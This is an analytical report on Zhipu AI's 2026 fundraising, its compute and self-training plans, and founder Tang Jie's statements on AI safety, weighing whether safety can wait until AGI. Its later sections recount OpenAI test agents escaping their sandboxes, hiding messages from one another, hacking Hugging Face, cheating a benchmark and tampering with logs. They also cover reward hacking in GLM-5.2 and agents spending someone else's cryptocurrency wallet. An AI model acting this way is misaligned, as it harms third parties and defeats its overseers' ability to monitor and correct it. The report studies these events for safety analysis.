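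Competitors were raising money too. DeepSeek, which had refused outside investment for nearly three years, completed its first round, of RMB 50 billion, in June. MiniMax raised about HK$16 billion in July from new shares and a zero-interest convertible bond, the combination Zhipu used two months later. 字母榜 describes this as a race towards AGI, and a developer that stopped raising money might well have fallen behind in hiring and computing. But rivalry doesn't explain why Zhipu had to raise money in September, since DeepSeek and MiniMax raised theirs before or around the time of Zhipu's July placement.

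The shortage of computing power is the most convincing reason Zhipu wanted the money, and the end of the July restriction best explains the timing. The company was probably also worried about its share price.

### How Zhipu divided the money

The September filing divides the proceeds into three parts. The table compares them with the July placement, using net proceeds of about $4.0 billion for July and $5.0 billion for September.

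| Use | July placement | September financing |
|---|---|---|
| Research, models and computing | 55%, about $2.2 billion | 60%, about $3.0 billion |
| Business expansion, investments and acquisitions | 15%, about $0.6 billion | 15%, about $0.75 billion |
| Capital structure, working capital and general purposes | 30%, about $1.2 billion | 25%, about $1.25 billion |
| Deadline for spending it | End of 2027 | 30 June 2028 |

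The 60% covers the next generation of GLM, the fully self-training system, and the computing and infrastructure for training models and serving customers. Wallstreetcn's account of the filing gives no further breakdown, so the division between research and day-to-day service is unknown. That division matters for judging the investment because spending on serving customers should bring in revenue within months, but a new base model may bring in nothing if it disappoints.

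Zhipu has already made some acquisitions of the kind the 15% is meant to fund. In May it bought Beijing Hongzuan for about RMB 360 million, mainly for its property and equipment. In June it bought 60% of XCore Sigma, a Beijing developer of AI infrastructure, for RMB 292 million. The 15% is worth nearly eight times those two purchases combined.

The last 25% could go towards repaying debt, but it would cover less than half of the convertible bond, which is due nine months before the deadline for spending the proceeds. Zhipu therefore cannot use the proceeds to repay the bondholders in full and still spend the rest as planned.

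None of the three parts is set aside for safety. Zhipu could pay for safety research out of the 60%, as it said it would with the research share in July. In the July filing, Zhipu listed "rigorous safety governance" among four research aims and promised to recruit specialists in AI safety, but gave no amount for either. Investors therefore cannot check how much of the $9 billion from the two deals will go to safety, or whether any of it has.

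### Training, inference and Chinese chips

Zhipu needs computing power for training and for inference, which is running the finished model for customers. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Inference is easier to spread over separate groups of machines, and Zhipu needs more computing power for it as sales grow.

Zhipu has recently concentrated its training on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. GLM-5.3 received an extra month of post-training, which consisted largely of this method, and completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's own test of real coding work. Some of the training tasks would take an engineer several days. Each attempt at one of these uses a lot of computing, and the model may need many attempts to succeed.

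Zhipu expects further gains from this method, but it said in its interim results that how capable a model can become depends on its pre-training, the first stage, when it learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Once post-training reaches its limit, Zhipu will have to improve the base model again. It is training a new base model that is meant to be larger, work with more text at once, and handle text and images in a single system. This is probably among the most expensive items in the plan.

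Zhipu has turned to Chinese chips for inference, partly because the Entity List prevents it from freely ordering Nvidia's. By August it was using a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese chips. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model released that month, was its first to serve very large numbers of requests entirely on such chips.

Adapting a model to different chips takes a lot of engineering. Zhipu identified memory as the main weakness of the Chinese chips, which hold less data and move it more slowly. Long documents and long coding jobs are especially difficult because a model must store a record of the text it is working on. Zhipu rewrote its software to do extra calculation where this meant the chips had to move less data. It also divided the work among separate groups of chips. One group converts images and other input into a form the model can use, another processes the user's request,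 and another generates the answer token by token. Zhipu can then add chips to whichever group is the bottleneck.

Zhipu reported that these changes tripled performance on the same hardware. It also said that the cost per token for coding was now comparable to that of mainstream imported chips, but it did not name those chips. The comparison is Zhipu's own and covers only inference. Zhipu calls Chinese chips a primary resource for serving customers but makes no similar claim about training its largest models, which is harder.

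### The aims of the Touch High plan

On 11 July, two days after signing the first placement, Tang sent employees a letter titled *巨浪已来* ("The great wave has arrived"). He announced a two-year research programme called Touch High and wrote that the company "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications", as Jiang reported. The programme has three technical aims, which Tang called mountains, and a fourth strand on safety. In the July filing, Zhipu describes the same aims and commits money to them.

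One of Zhipu's aims is for its models to carry out tasks of more than ten thousand steps, working for weeks, months or even years without forgetting the goal. A model would have to break an ambitious goal into thousands of smaller jobs and remember what it had learned. Tang gave the example of searching for a software flaw, which requires a hacker to read the code, set up a test system, try different attacks and rule out false alarms. A model may be less talented than the best hackers, but it can work all day and run as thousands of copies.

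Another is a system of autonomous agents that work together like the staff of a company. Some would plan, some would write code or check results, and others would allocate computing power. Tang had earlier talked about a "one-person company", in which one human directs many AI agents, and now foresaw a "no-people company". 字母榜 points out that adding agents also multiplies confusion, duplicated work and errors. A person or an agent still has to assign permissions and check the results.

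The final aim is self-training, in which AI takes over training AI. Such a system can learn from the records that long tasks produce, and a group of agents could build and check its training material. All of these aims require a model that can judge whether its own work is correct. Zhipu considers this ability the threshold for fully autonomous AI and does not claim to have reached it.

虎嗅网's *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026) read the letter as an attempt to protect Zhipu's share price. MiniMax's shares had collapsed days earlier, after early investors became free to sell, and the market had begun to value MiniMax by its revenue and user numbers. Tang barely mentioned coding, Zhipu's most successful product. On this view, he wanted investors to value Zhipu as an AGI developer before they came to see it as a software company, since nobody can measure progress towards AGI by current sales.

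The timing makes that reading plausible, and a founder's letter can serve two purposes. But Zhipu kept inviting investors to judge it by revenue. Its August results were full of sales figures, and in September it raised its ARR forecast. It also committed large sums to the research described in the letter. Zhipu needs rapidly growing sales to keep paying for the plan, which makes Tang's promise not to pursue short-term income look weaker.

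### The fully self-training system

Zhipu calls its version of the last aim Fully Self Training. Each generation of GLM would create the data and practice tasks for training the next one and improve the software that runs it. The company describes this as recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI improves the process that builds AI. It explains how the work is done so far in its interim results.

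It begins with data. Zhipu says that developers have nearly exhausted the supply of good public text, while the next base model needs trillions of tokens. So one model writes solutions and other material, and a second model reviews and tests them. Material that survives goes through four filters:

1. A program checks fixed rules, for example whether code compiles and whether the format is right.
2. The system runs the code in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage, to see whether it works.
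3. A model reviews the result again.
4. People check a sample.

The rest of the money goes into training. A stronger model can write harder problems and check them more strictly, which should produce better training data for the next model.

The system also builds environments, practice tasks in which a model acts and receives a score. In a coding environment, for example, the model might have to repair a large program, and an automatic test would check whether it had succeeded. Zhipu wants thousands of these, far more than its staff could write by hand. Research agents study real professional work and turn jobs that would take a senior engineer several days into tasks a computer can run. Judge agents then try each task to confirm that it can be solved.

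Every task also needs a verifier, a program that marks the attempts. Zhipu generates the verifiers without showing the correct answers to the system that writes them. It then studies how models attempt the tasks, looking for shortcuts that would earn a pass without doing the work, because a model rewarded for passing a test may learn to fool it, a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. A verifier must pass three checks before Zhipu uses it. Presumably, it must pass a correct solution, fail an attempt that does nothing, and fail an unsolved task. The verifier gives each attempt a pass or fail, which training uses as the reward.

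Zhipu also uses the system to improve the infrastructure. An agent based on GLM-5.3 helped engineers write and speed up the low-level programs that run GLM-5.3-Flash on Chinese chips. Zhipu said this halved development time for such programs. It said in one passage that performance tripled as a result, and in another that performance improved by 300%, which would strictly mean a fourfold increase.

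Zhipu acknowledges that many engineers still take part and that building environments requires considerable human work. The company has shown that GLM can do useful parts of the work, so training is partly automated, but a fully self-training system remains a goal.

Whether the process will speed up with each generation depends largely on verification. Code suits this method because a computer can run it to test whether it works. Legal advice or a business plan has no such test, so another model has to judge it. If both models miss the same error, it can pass every automatic filter and enter the training data. Human spot checks should catch some errors, but people can inspect only a small fraction of trillions of tokens. Zhipu says that the quality of the data now depends on how well its models can verify it.

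Self-training also helps to explain why Zhipu needs so much money. 字母榜 notes that it may save labour but not computing power, and could well use more computing power, because models have to produce, attempt and check an enormous number of tasks. Zhipu's staff of 981 cost RMB 482 million in the first half, less than a quarter of what the company spent on research. Replacing engineers' time with computing would speed up development but probably wouldn't make it cheaper.

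### What $5 billion buys

Zhipu plans to spend about $5.2 billion from the July and September deals on research and computing. If it spends that evenly over the two years to June 2028, the new money will provide $2.6 billion a year, before counting any revenue. That is about three times the rate in the first half of 2026, when Zhipu was spending about $840 million a year on research and serving customers combined.

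How much computing the money buys depends on the price of chips, and Zhipu rents much of its capacity. If an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, renting one from mid-September 2026 to the end of June 2028 would cost about $31,000, and the September deal's $3.0 billion would pay for just under 100,000 chips over that period. That is close to the number of Chinese chips Zhipu was already using for inference, although chips differ greatly in computing power. Building a data centre costs more at the outset. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of power would cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the whole $5 billion would pay for 80 to 100 megawatts.

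Zhipu is well funded by Chinese standards. It raised about $9 billion in the July and September deals, compared with roughly $7.5 billion in DeepSeek's first round and $2 billion in MiniMax's July financing. However, $3 billion of Zhipu's total is debt that it may have to repay within a year, so these figures somewhat overstate its advantage over DeepSeek. Money is not decisive at this scale, as Moonshot showed when its Kimi models overtook GLM in the same month that Zhipu raised $4 billion.

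American developers operate on a larger scale. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports, from a securities filing, that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $185 million a day, more than the $142 million that Zhipu earned in the first half of the year. Four weeks of Anthropic's revenue would cover Zhipu's September financing. Anthropic also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, roughly 180 times what Zhipu raised in September. The spending is spread over a number of years, and Anthropic does not have the cash for it today, but the commitments give it a claim on future computing power that no financing of Zhipu's size could match.

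More money would not close the gap by itself, because China lacks advanced chips. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work. Zhipu competes with other Chinese companies for that limited supply, so if they all raise more money at once, part of it will push up chip prices.

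## What Tang Jie has said about safety and AGI

### The September remark

No original has been found for the remark about safety that Tang reportedly made in September 2026, so it is unclear when and where he made it, what words he used, or what question he was answering. "Lower-order" may have been his own phrase or a commentator's summary of something longer. The remark is best treated as an unconfirmed paraphrase. Tang's other statements are better evidence of what he thinks, because most have a date and at least some of their original wording.

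The English phrase is ambiguous, because a lower-order concern can be one that matters less or one that comes later in a sequence. If Tang was speaking Chinese, the word for safety adds another ambiguity, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. It covers keeping AI under human control, keeping hackers out of a network and protecting a country from its enemies.

The timing could also have affected what Tang meant. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that several American AI leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for slower development, and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". If someone asked Tang about those calls, he may have meant only that a slowdown mattered less than progress.

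Earlier that month, 肖茜 (Xiao Qian, 2026), deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua, Tang's own university, had described his views very differently. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, Xiao argued that China and the United States were starting to agree on the importance of AI safety. Xiao gave Tang and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as the Chinese examples, writing that both had recently talked publicly about AGI and had stressed safety assessment and responsible deployment. Xiao was arguing for talks between the two governments and so had a reason to look for common ground. Even so, this account is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tang thinks safety can wait.

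### Statements from 2024 to May 2026

Tang's public statements on safety go back to at least 2024, when he attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts on extreme risks. He signed a statement that called AI safety a global public good, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a separate statement on red lines that AI should not cross.

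A global public good, such as disease control, benefits every country, but each is tempted to leave it to the others. The statement Tang signed came from a meeting in Venice. Its signatories warned that malicious use of advanced AI, or a loss of human control over it, could be catastrophic for humanity, and that the science needed to control such systems did not yet exist. They wanted governments to prepare for emergencies, demand evidence of safety from developers and pay for independent research.

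Organisers write joint statements so that many people can sign them, and Tang's signature doesn't show how he ranked safety against his other aims. But the signatories asked for preparation before very capable AI arrived, so someone who believed safety work could start after AGI would have had little reason to sign.

In 2025 Tang co-authored a position paper, *The superalignment of superhuman intelligence with large language models*. Superalignment means keeping AI systems that are much smarter than people in line with human intent. Developers usually align a model by having people judge its answers and then training it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This stops working when the answers are too hard for people to judge.

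The paper proposes a framework with three parts, each of which can be a model:

1. An attacker writes questions designed to expose the learner's weaknesses.
2. The learner, which is the model being aligned, answers them.
3. A critic explains what is wrong with each answer, with a small amount of help from human experts.

The learner then trains on the criticism, and the attacker looks for new weaknesses. If the learner writes a computer program too long for any person to check, the critic could point to one suspicious passage for a person to check. The critic is the weak point, because the learner can keep any fault the critic misses. The paper describes a research programme and does not demonstrate that the method works on a model smarter than its overseers.

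This framework closely resembles Zhipu's current process for producing training data, in which one model writes material, another reviews it, and people check a sample. Much of the same research could therefore make a model both more capable and better aligned, and a company could reasonably describe it as capability work or alignment work. The paper also treats superalignment as a current problem, on the grounds that models already outperform people in some respects.

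By May 2026 Tang was writing mostly about capability. In a post on X that month, he argued that long tasks were the most likely breakthrough of the year, and 网易 read the post as a preview of where Zhipu's founder expected the next contest to be. But Inferential Gap quoted another of his X posts from May, in which he wrote that, as the wave of new technology arrived, "we must also start thinking seriously about how to regulate it". He was calling for that thinking to start now, though the quoted sentence doesn't commit him to any particular rule.

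### The letter of 11 July 2026

Tang's fullest statement on safety is *巨浪已来*, the letter in which he announced the Touch High research programme. 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) gives the text. The letter was internal, but Tang addressed it to "partners" who care about the future of AI as well as to Zhipu's staff, so he probably expected outsiders to read it.

Safety is the last of the programme's four strands. TechNode translates its name as "extreme safety governance", and Inferential Gap as "safety governance to the highest standard". Tang wrote that he most wanted to emphasise this strand, and that the more capable AI becomes, the firmer its safety constraints must be.

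Tang promised that Zhipu would write human ethics, social norms and Chinese law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms, rather than rely on protections added to a finished model. He also promised that the company would invest heavily in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's decisions from its internal workings, and take part in international AI governance.

The promise about axioms describes an aim more than a method, because developers cannot write a rule into a neural network that it must obey. They train it with examples and rewards, and it may learn something slightly different from what they intended. The reference to Chinese law and a statement that AI must serve national strategy show that Tang's idea of safety includes complying with the state's rules as well as preventing disasters.

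Tang said safety was urgent because leading developers abroad had held back the full release of their best models over the risks, and the head of one had warned that AI would reshape the global balance of power. He did not claim that any of these models was AGI. In July, then, he thought that existing AI was dangerous enough to justify work on safety.

Two of his sentences bear directly on the September remark. He wrote that superintelligence development and superalignment research must advance together, which rules out postponing the research. He also wrote that once a technology becomes powerful enough to change the course of civilisation, safety is no longer an accessory but the precondition for the technology's survival and permitted use.

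Inferential Gap rightly quotes that second sentence as evidence that Tang takes safety seriously. But "no longer" implies that safety can be an accessory while a technology is weaker. A hurried reader could shorten the sentence to "safety is secondary until AI is powerful enough", which is very close to the September remark.

字母榜 had already read Tang's letter in a similar way two days after it appeared, saying that the programme had a safety strand because people must restrain AI once it passes human intelligence. Tang had not written that. He tied safety constraints to rising capability and never said at what point the work should begin.

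Other parts of the letter are harder to reconcile with caution. Tang wrote that speed matters most in the era of large models, that the trend is irreversible, and that failing to reach the summit counts as failure. He wanted AI to train itself, rewriting its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that the physical limits of human engineers would no longer slow its progress. Those limits also give people time to inspect each change.

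Tang also did not explain what Zhipu would do if superalignment research fell behind. If that research and Zhipu's models must advance together, the company would sometimes have to hold back its models until the research caught up, and Tang did not commit to doing so.

### What Tang means by AGI

The September remark depends heavily on how Tang defines AGI, and his definition is unusually demanding. He wrote in the letter that AGI is the sum of all human intelligence, not that of any one genius. He said it should be able to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity, and he called this the only standard for judging whether AI has truly reached the summit.

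Google DeepMind's report *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, contains a similar test, as 字母榜 pointed out. The test is whether an AI with all the information available in Einstein's time could work out general relativity by itself. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis acknowledged that AI could not yet do this.

A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is based on paid jobs, without producing anything comparable to relativity. If safety were a low priority until AI met Tang's definition, it might still be one after AI had replaced people in most jobs. Under a looser definition, the remark might apply for only a few more months, or might already no longer apply.

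Tang does not use the term consistently. Later in the letter, he summarised an argument from the DeepMind report about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to the report, growth in computing power could produce superintelligence even if no single model ever became smarter than a person. If the number of AGI systems the world can run grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years, which implies about 1,000 at the start. They would think much faster than people and copy experience to one another freely, so together they would amount to a superintelligence.

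In that argument, one AGI system is about as capable as one person. By Tang's definition, AGI matches all of humanity, which is much closer to what DeepMind means by superintelligence. So even if Tang did say "until AGI", the phrase could refer to either of two very different points.

Tang's interest in superintelligence also sets him apart from many of his Chinese peers. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) had the impression that Chinese AI companies were beginning to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, and suspected that this affected how they thought about risk. A developer who expects AI to stop at roughly human level may reasonably worry more about jobs and misuse than about losing control. The impression may be right about the industry, but it doesn't fit Tang's letter well, because he described superintelligence as the next stage after AGI and expected AI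 eventually to approach consciousness.

### Openness as a source of security

Tang also argued in the July letter that openness makes AI safer. He wrote that real *anquan* comes from many people building, sharing and supervising a technology in the open, and cannot rest on barriers. He objected to a few people owning advanced AI or being able to withdraw it whenever they liked. He cited GLM-5.2 and its permissive licence as proof of the company's position.

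The argument has respectable support. Many independent examiners can find flaws faster than one company's staff, and defenders need good tools as much as attackers do. The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* reports that after Washington restricted a frontier model, 100 cybersecurity experts signed an open letter arguing that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers, who would get capable models anyway. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in its response to a July 2026 attack by an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, according to Inferential Gap.

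The main objection is that Zhipu gives up control of a model when it publishes the weights, and the people who then remove the safeguards may want to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

Tang's argument works better for ordinary software than for AI models. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and most users install it. If a model is found to give dangerous help, the developer can train a safer version, but people who want that help will keep the old one. Openness is more useful for research. Scientists outside Zhipu can study how GLM works internally because they have the weights, which is the research Tang wants to expand.

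Openness also addresses another of Tang's worries, that a few companies will control the most powerful technology. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who shares this concern. He wrote in September that the best AI should be open and cheap for everyone and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. Publishing weights does reduce that concentration of power, but it also means giving up control over misuse, and there is no agreed way to compare the two dangers.

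Zhipu has a commercial interest in the argument, since its models have spread worldwide largely because they are free. But Tang may also have taken a political risk by making it. Reuters had just reported that Chinese officials were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced open models, so The Next Web saw him as arguing against his own government's direction.

For Tang, then, releasing a model can count as a safety measure. He could oppose restrictions on AI, or give them low priority, and still believe his views on safety were consistent.

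### Self-improvement and human oversight

On 17 September, four days after Zhipu announced the financing, Tang posted at length on X about recursive self-improvement. 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) identifies him as the company's founder and chief scientist. According to 东方财富网's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026), he wrote about moving GLM-5.3-Flash to Chinese chips, which took two weeks, with GLM-5.3 doing most of the work.

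Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the loop already existed, in which the model improves the system that runs it and the improved system then serves the model. People still set the goals, build the environment that gives the AI feedback and review every high-risk change, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026). He added that engineers were moving from solving problems to designing feedback.

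The post explains that a 20% fall in throughput, the amount of work the system handles in a given time, shows an AI agent that something is wrong but not where. A full test takes hours, so trial and error is slow. Zhipu's engineers therefore gave the agent many small, quick tests that checked whether a calculation was correct, where the system was spending its time and which option was faster under which conditions. In one case, the agent found that a software lock was preventing data transfers from running alongside other work. Fixing this reduced the transfers' overhead from more than 30% to less than 1%.

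These tests measure correctness and speed. No equally easy test can show an agent whether a change will make the system harder for people to supervise, so human reviewers have to judge that. As agents produce more changes, reviewers will increasingly have to rely on a person or program to identify the high-risk ones. A dangerous change mislabelled as low-risk could go through without anyone looking at it.

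Even so, Tang described human review as a normal part of the work in the same month as the remark about safety. Some coverage left this out. The headline in 澎湃新闻 described AI "autonomously" optimising a cluster of 100,000 chips, which gives little idea of how much people still did. A summary of the remark about safety could easily have left out a qualification in the same way.

Tang was more explicit about the risks in the autumn. On 2 November, Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang had called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and argued that it could transform research while creating new risks for human oversight. If developers reach AGI through self-improvement, those risks must begin before AGI arrives.

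### How the September remark could fit the record

The least likely explanation is that Tang changed his mind after July. He would have had to abandon the view that superalignment must keep pace with superintelligence, then start worrying about oversight again by early November. His post of 17 September shows no sign of this.

Tang may instead have adapted his message to his audience. In July he wrote to staff and investors the week Zhipu agreed to sell about $4 billion of shares, and a promise of strict safety would have reassured some of them. In September, China's foreign ministry was attacking calls for a slowdown, so a Chinese speaker had good reason to play safety down. This explanation is plausible, but it can't be tested without knowing whom he was addressing in September. It also assumes that neither audience would see what he told the other, although his July letter reached the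 press the day he sent it.

Alternatively, Tang may believe that the serious risks begin only with AGI. His sentence about technologies powerful enough to change civilisation offers some support for this, because it sets a threshold, but most of the other evidence is against it. In July he cited the risks of models that already existed, and in the autumn he warned about risks that would arise on the way to AGI. He could still believe that today's dangers are small compared with later ones, but that would not mean that safety could wait.

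If the remark is genuine, he was most likely ranking Zhipu's present priorities. Most of the July letter is about making AI more capable, and he treats falling behind as the worst outcome for the company. He could put capability first and still want safety research to continue. This ranking fits poorly with his claim that safety was the strand he most wanted to emphasise. It is also unclear how long the ranking would last. By Tang's definition of AGI, safety could remain second throughout the years in which AI learns to do most human work.

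## Whether safety can wait until AGI

Tang has never published a full argument that safety can wait, and much of what he has written points the other way. But other AI researchers and developers hold parts of that view, and together the parts make a serious argument. At its strongest, it has four premises:

1. AI systems short of AGI can do only limited harm.
2. Safety methods built for today's models may not work on AGI.
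3. Researchers cannot study a dangerous ability until some model has it.
4. A company that falls behind has no influence over how safely others build AGI.

The conclusion is that a developer who cares about safety should put capability first until it reaches AGI.

Putting capability first can mean believing that safety matters less now than it will later, giving it a smaller share of money and staff for now, or leaving the work until AGI arrives. A 25-year-old can reasonably put rent ahead of a pension and pay little into it, but can't wait until 65 to start saving. Similarly, proof that today's AI is fairly harmless would justify ranking safety lower for now, but not starting the research later, because when to start depends on how long the research takes.

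### Harm from systems short of AGI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models ran as agents in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI called the testing routine and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

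Agents had already got around both restrictions in May, during training. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and used the same service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the testing could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which wiped the notes. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and using the internet again.

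On 11 July they began running their own code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They eventually reached 41 servers and took full control of at least one. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. OpenAI detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an attack on its systems.

Nobody had told the agents to attack either company. They were trying to pass the test, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in their messages were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, investigated the agents' behavior. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that within four hours the agents worked out how to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to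 get the scoring program to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Their efforts were pointless, because OpenAI's scoring program did not check how agents found their answers, and most of them already had the right one.

Experts disagreed over whether the agent had gone rogue. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, who said it had not, because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair, since hacking another company was plainly outside the task. Either way, a system that nobody calls AGI broke into a company without being told to and without any malicious goal.

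The harm has been limited so far, which a defender of waiting could cite. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, and it found no sign of changes to its public models. But the damage was small mainly because the agents were looking for test answers. An attacker who wanted to sabotage Hugging Face could have done much more with the same access.

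In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI began publishing reports of its own cases in September, starting with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and had published 19 by mid-October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several of them. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet, reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned", and made a payment from it to finish a task. A separate catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some deception.

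These lists show that such behaviour happens, but not how often. They include only the cases that someone noticed and chose to publish, out of the enormous number of tasks that agents carry out.

### The biology trial

The best evidence on the other side comes from biology. Many researchers worry that AI could teach an untrained person to make a dangerous virus, because models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work.

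Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

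Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, the AI group would do at least this well by chance about three times in four. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and novices were unlikely to spot the errors.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. There were also signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and AI users got further in nearly every stage of the work. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance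 of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the plausible range runs from a 25% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

The models tested are also old by now, since the trial ran from June to August 2025, and the researchers warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn novices into virologists, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people with some training.

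The trial and the July incident don't contradict each other. A novice in a laboratory has to handle cells, judge by eye whether they are healthy and avoid contaminating them, and a chatbot can only give advice. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, where an agent can do the work itself, try thousands of approaches and share whatever succeeds. So AI short of AGI may do little harm where manual skill is the main obstacle, but a great deal where it isn't. A company could reasonably have treated biological misuse by novices as a lower priority in 2025, but not hacking in 2026.

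### Methods that may not carry over

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a well-known defence of putting capability first in May 2024. Responding on X to calls for urgent work on controlling AI smarter than people, he wrote that the field first needed the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared the calls to someone in 1925 demanding a way to control airliners that cross oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He argued that nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented, and that decades of careful engineering on real machines made them safe. LeCun also doubted that language models would ever lead to human-level AI. If he was right, safety work on language models could turn out not to apply to the systems that reach that level.

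The history of aviation partly supports him. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air because of metal fatigue that their designers had underestimated, and engineers learned a lot from the wreckage. But work on aviation safety began long before jets. In 1926, a year after LeCun's imaginary conversation, the United States passed a law under which the government began to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. By the time jets arrived, inspectors and investigators had a generation of experience. Much of what a safety field builds up early is people, habits and institutions, which carry over when the technology changes.

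Reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task, has already persisted through several changes in AI design. In its account of the July incident, OpenAI recalls an agent from about a decade ago that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. It had little in common with a language model, apart from learning by trial and reward.

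Zhipu had the same problem with GLM-5.2. During training, an agent can pass an automatic coding test without solving anything, for example by downloading a finished solution from GitHub. GLM-5.2 did this more often than GLM-5.1, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Zhipu added a rule-based filter to flag suspicious tool use, and a separate language model judged whether each flagged action was a shortcut. If it was, the system blocked the action and gave GLM-5.2 dummy data instead of the answer, so that training could continue.

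The fix fails when the filter doesn't flag a shortcut, because the judge never sees it. The model then gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat the same way again. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that this had happened in training at OpenAI before the July incident. OpenAI's investigation supports him. It found that in one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software broke through its test interface, copied the original and got a high score.

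The premise that safety methods may not carry over to AGI is probably true of particular methods. Zhipu's rules for flagging tool calls will need constant revision, and a much more capable model may find shortcuts that no current judge would detect. But a team that has spent years catching models taking shortcuts will be better prepared for AGI than one that starts when AGI arrives.

Zhipu also had a commercial reason to deal with reward hacking, because a model that copies answers doesn't learn to program. Competition will usually push developers to solve safety problems of that kind. A company that puts capability first is more likely to neglect problems that don't hurt sales, such as how to supervise a model whose work nobody can check.

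### Studying dangerous abilities

The premise that an ability has to exist before anyone can study it is the most convincing of the four. Nobody at OpenAI had predicted that hundreds of agents would set up a message board, divide up the work and call themselves a "swarm". Some agents refused to join in, and a few acted to stop others from moving private data. Researchers could make these useful observations only because the models were capable enough to behave that way. Anthropic used similar reasoning in 2023 to explain why a company worried about AI should build advanced models.

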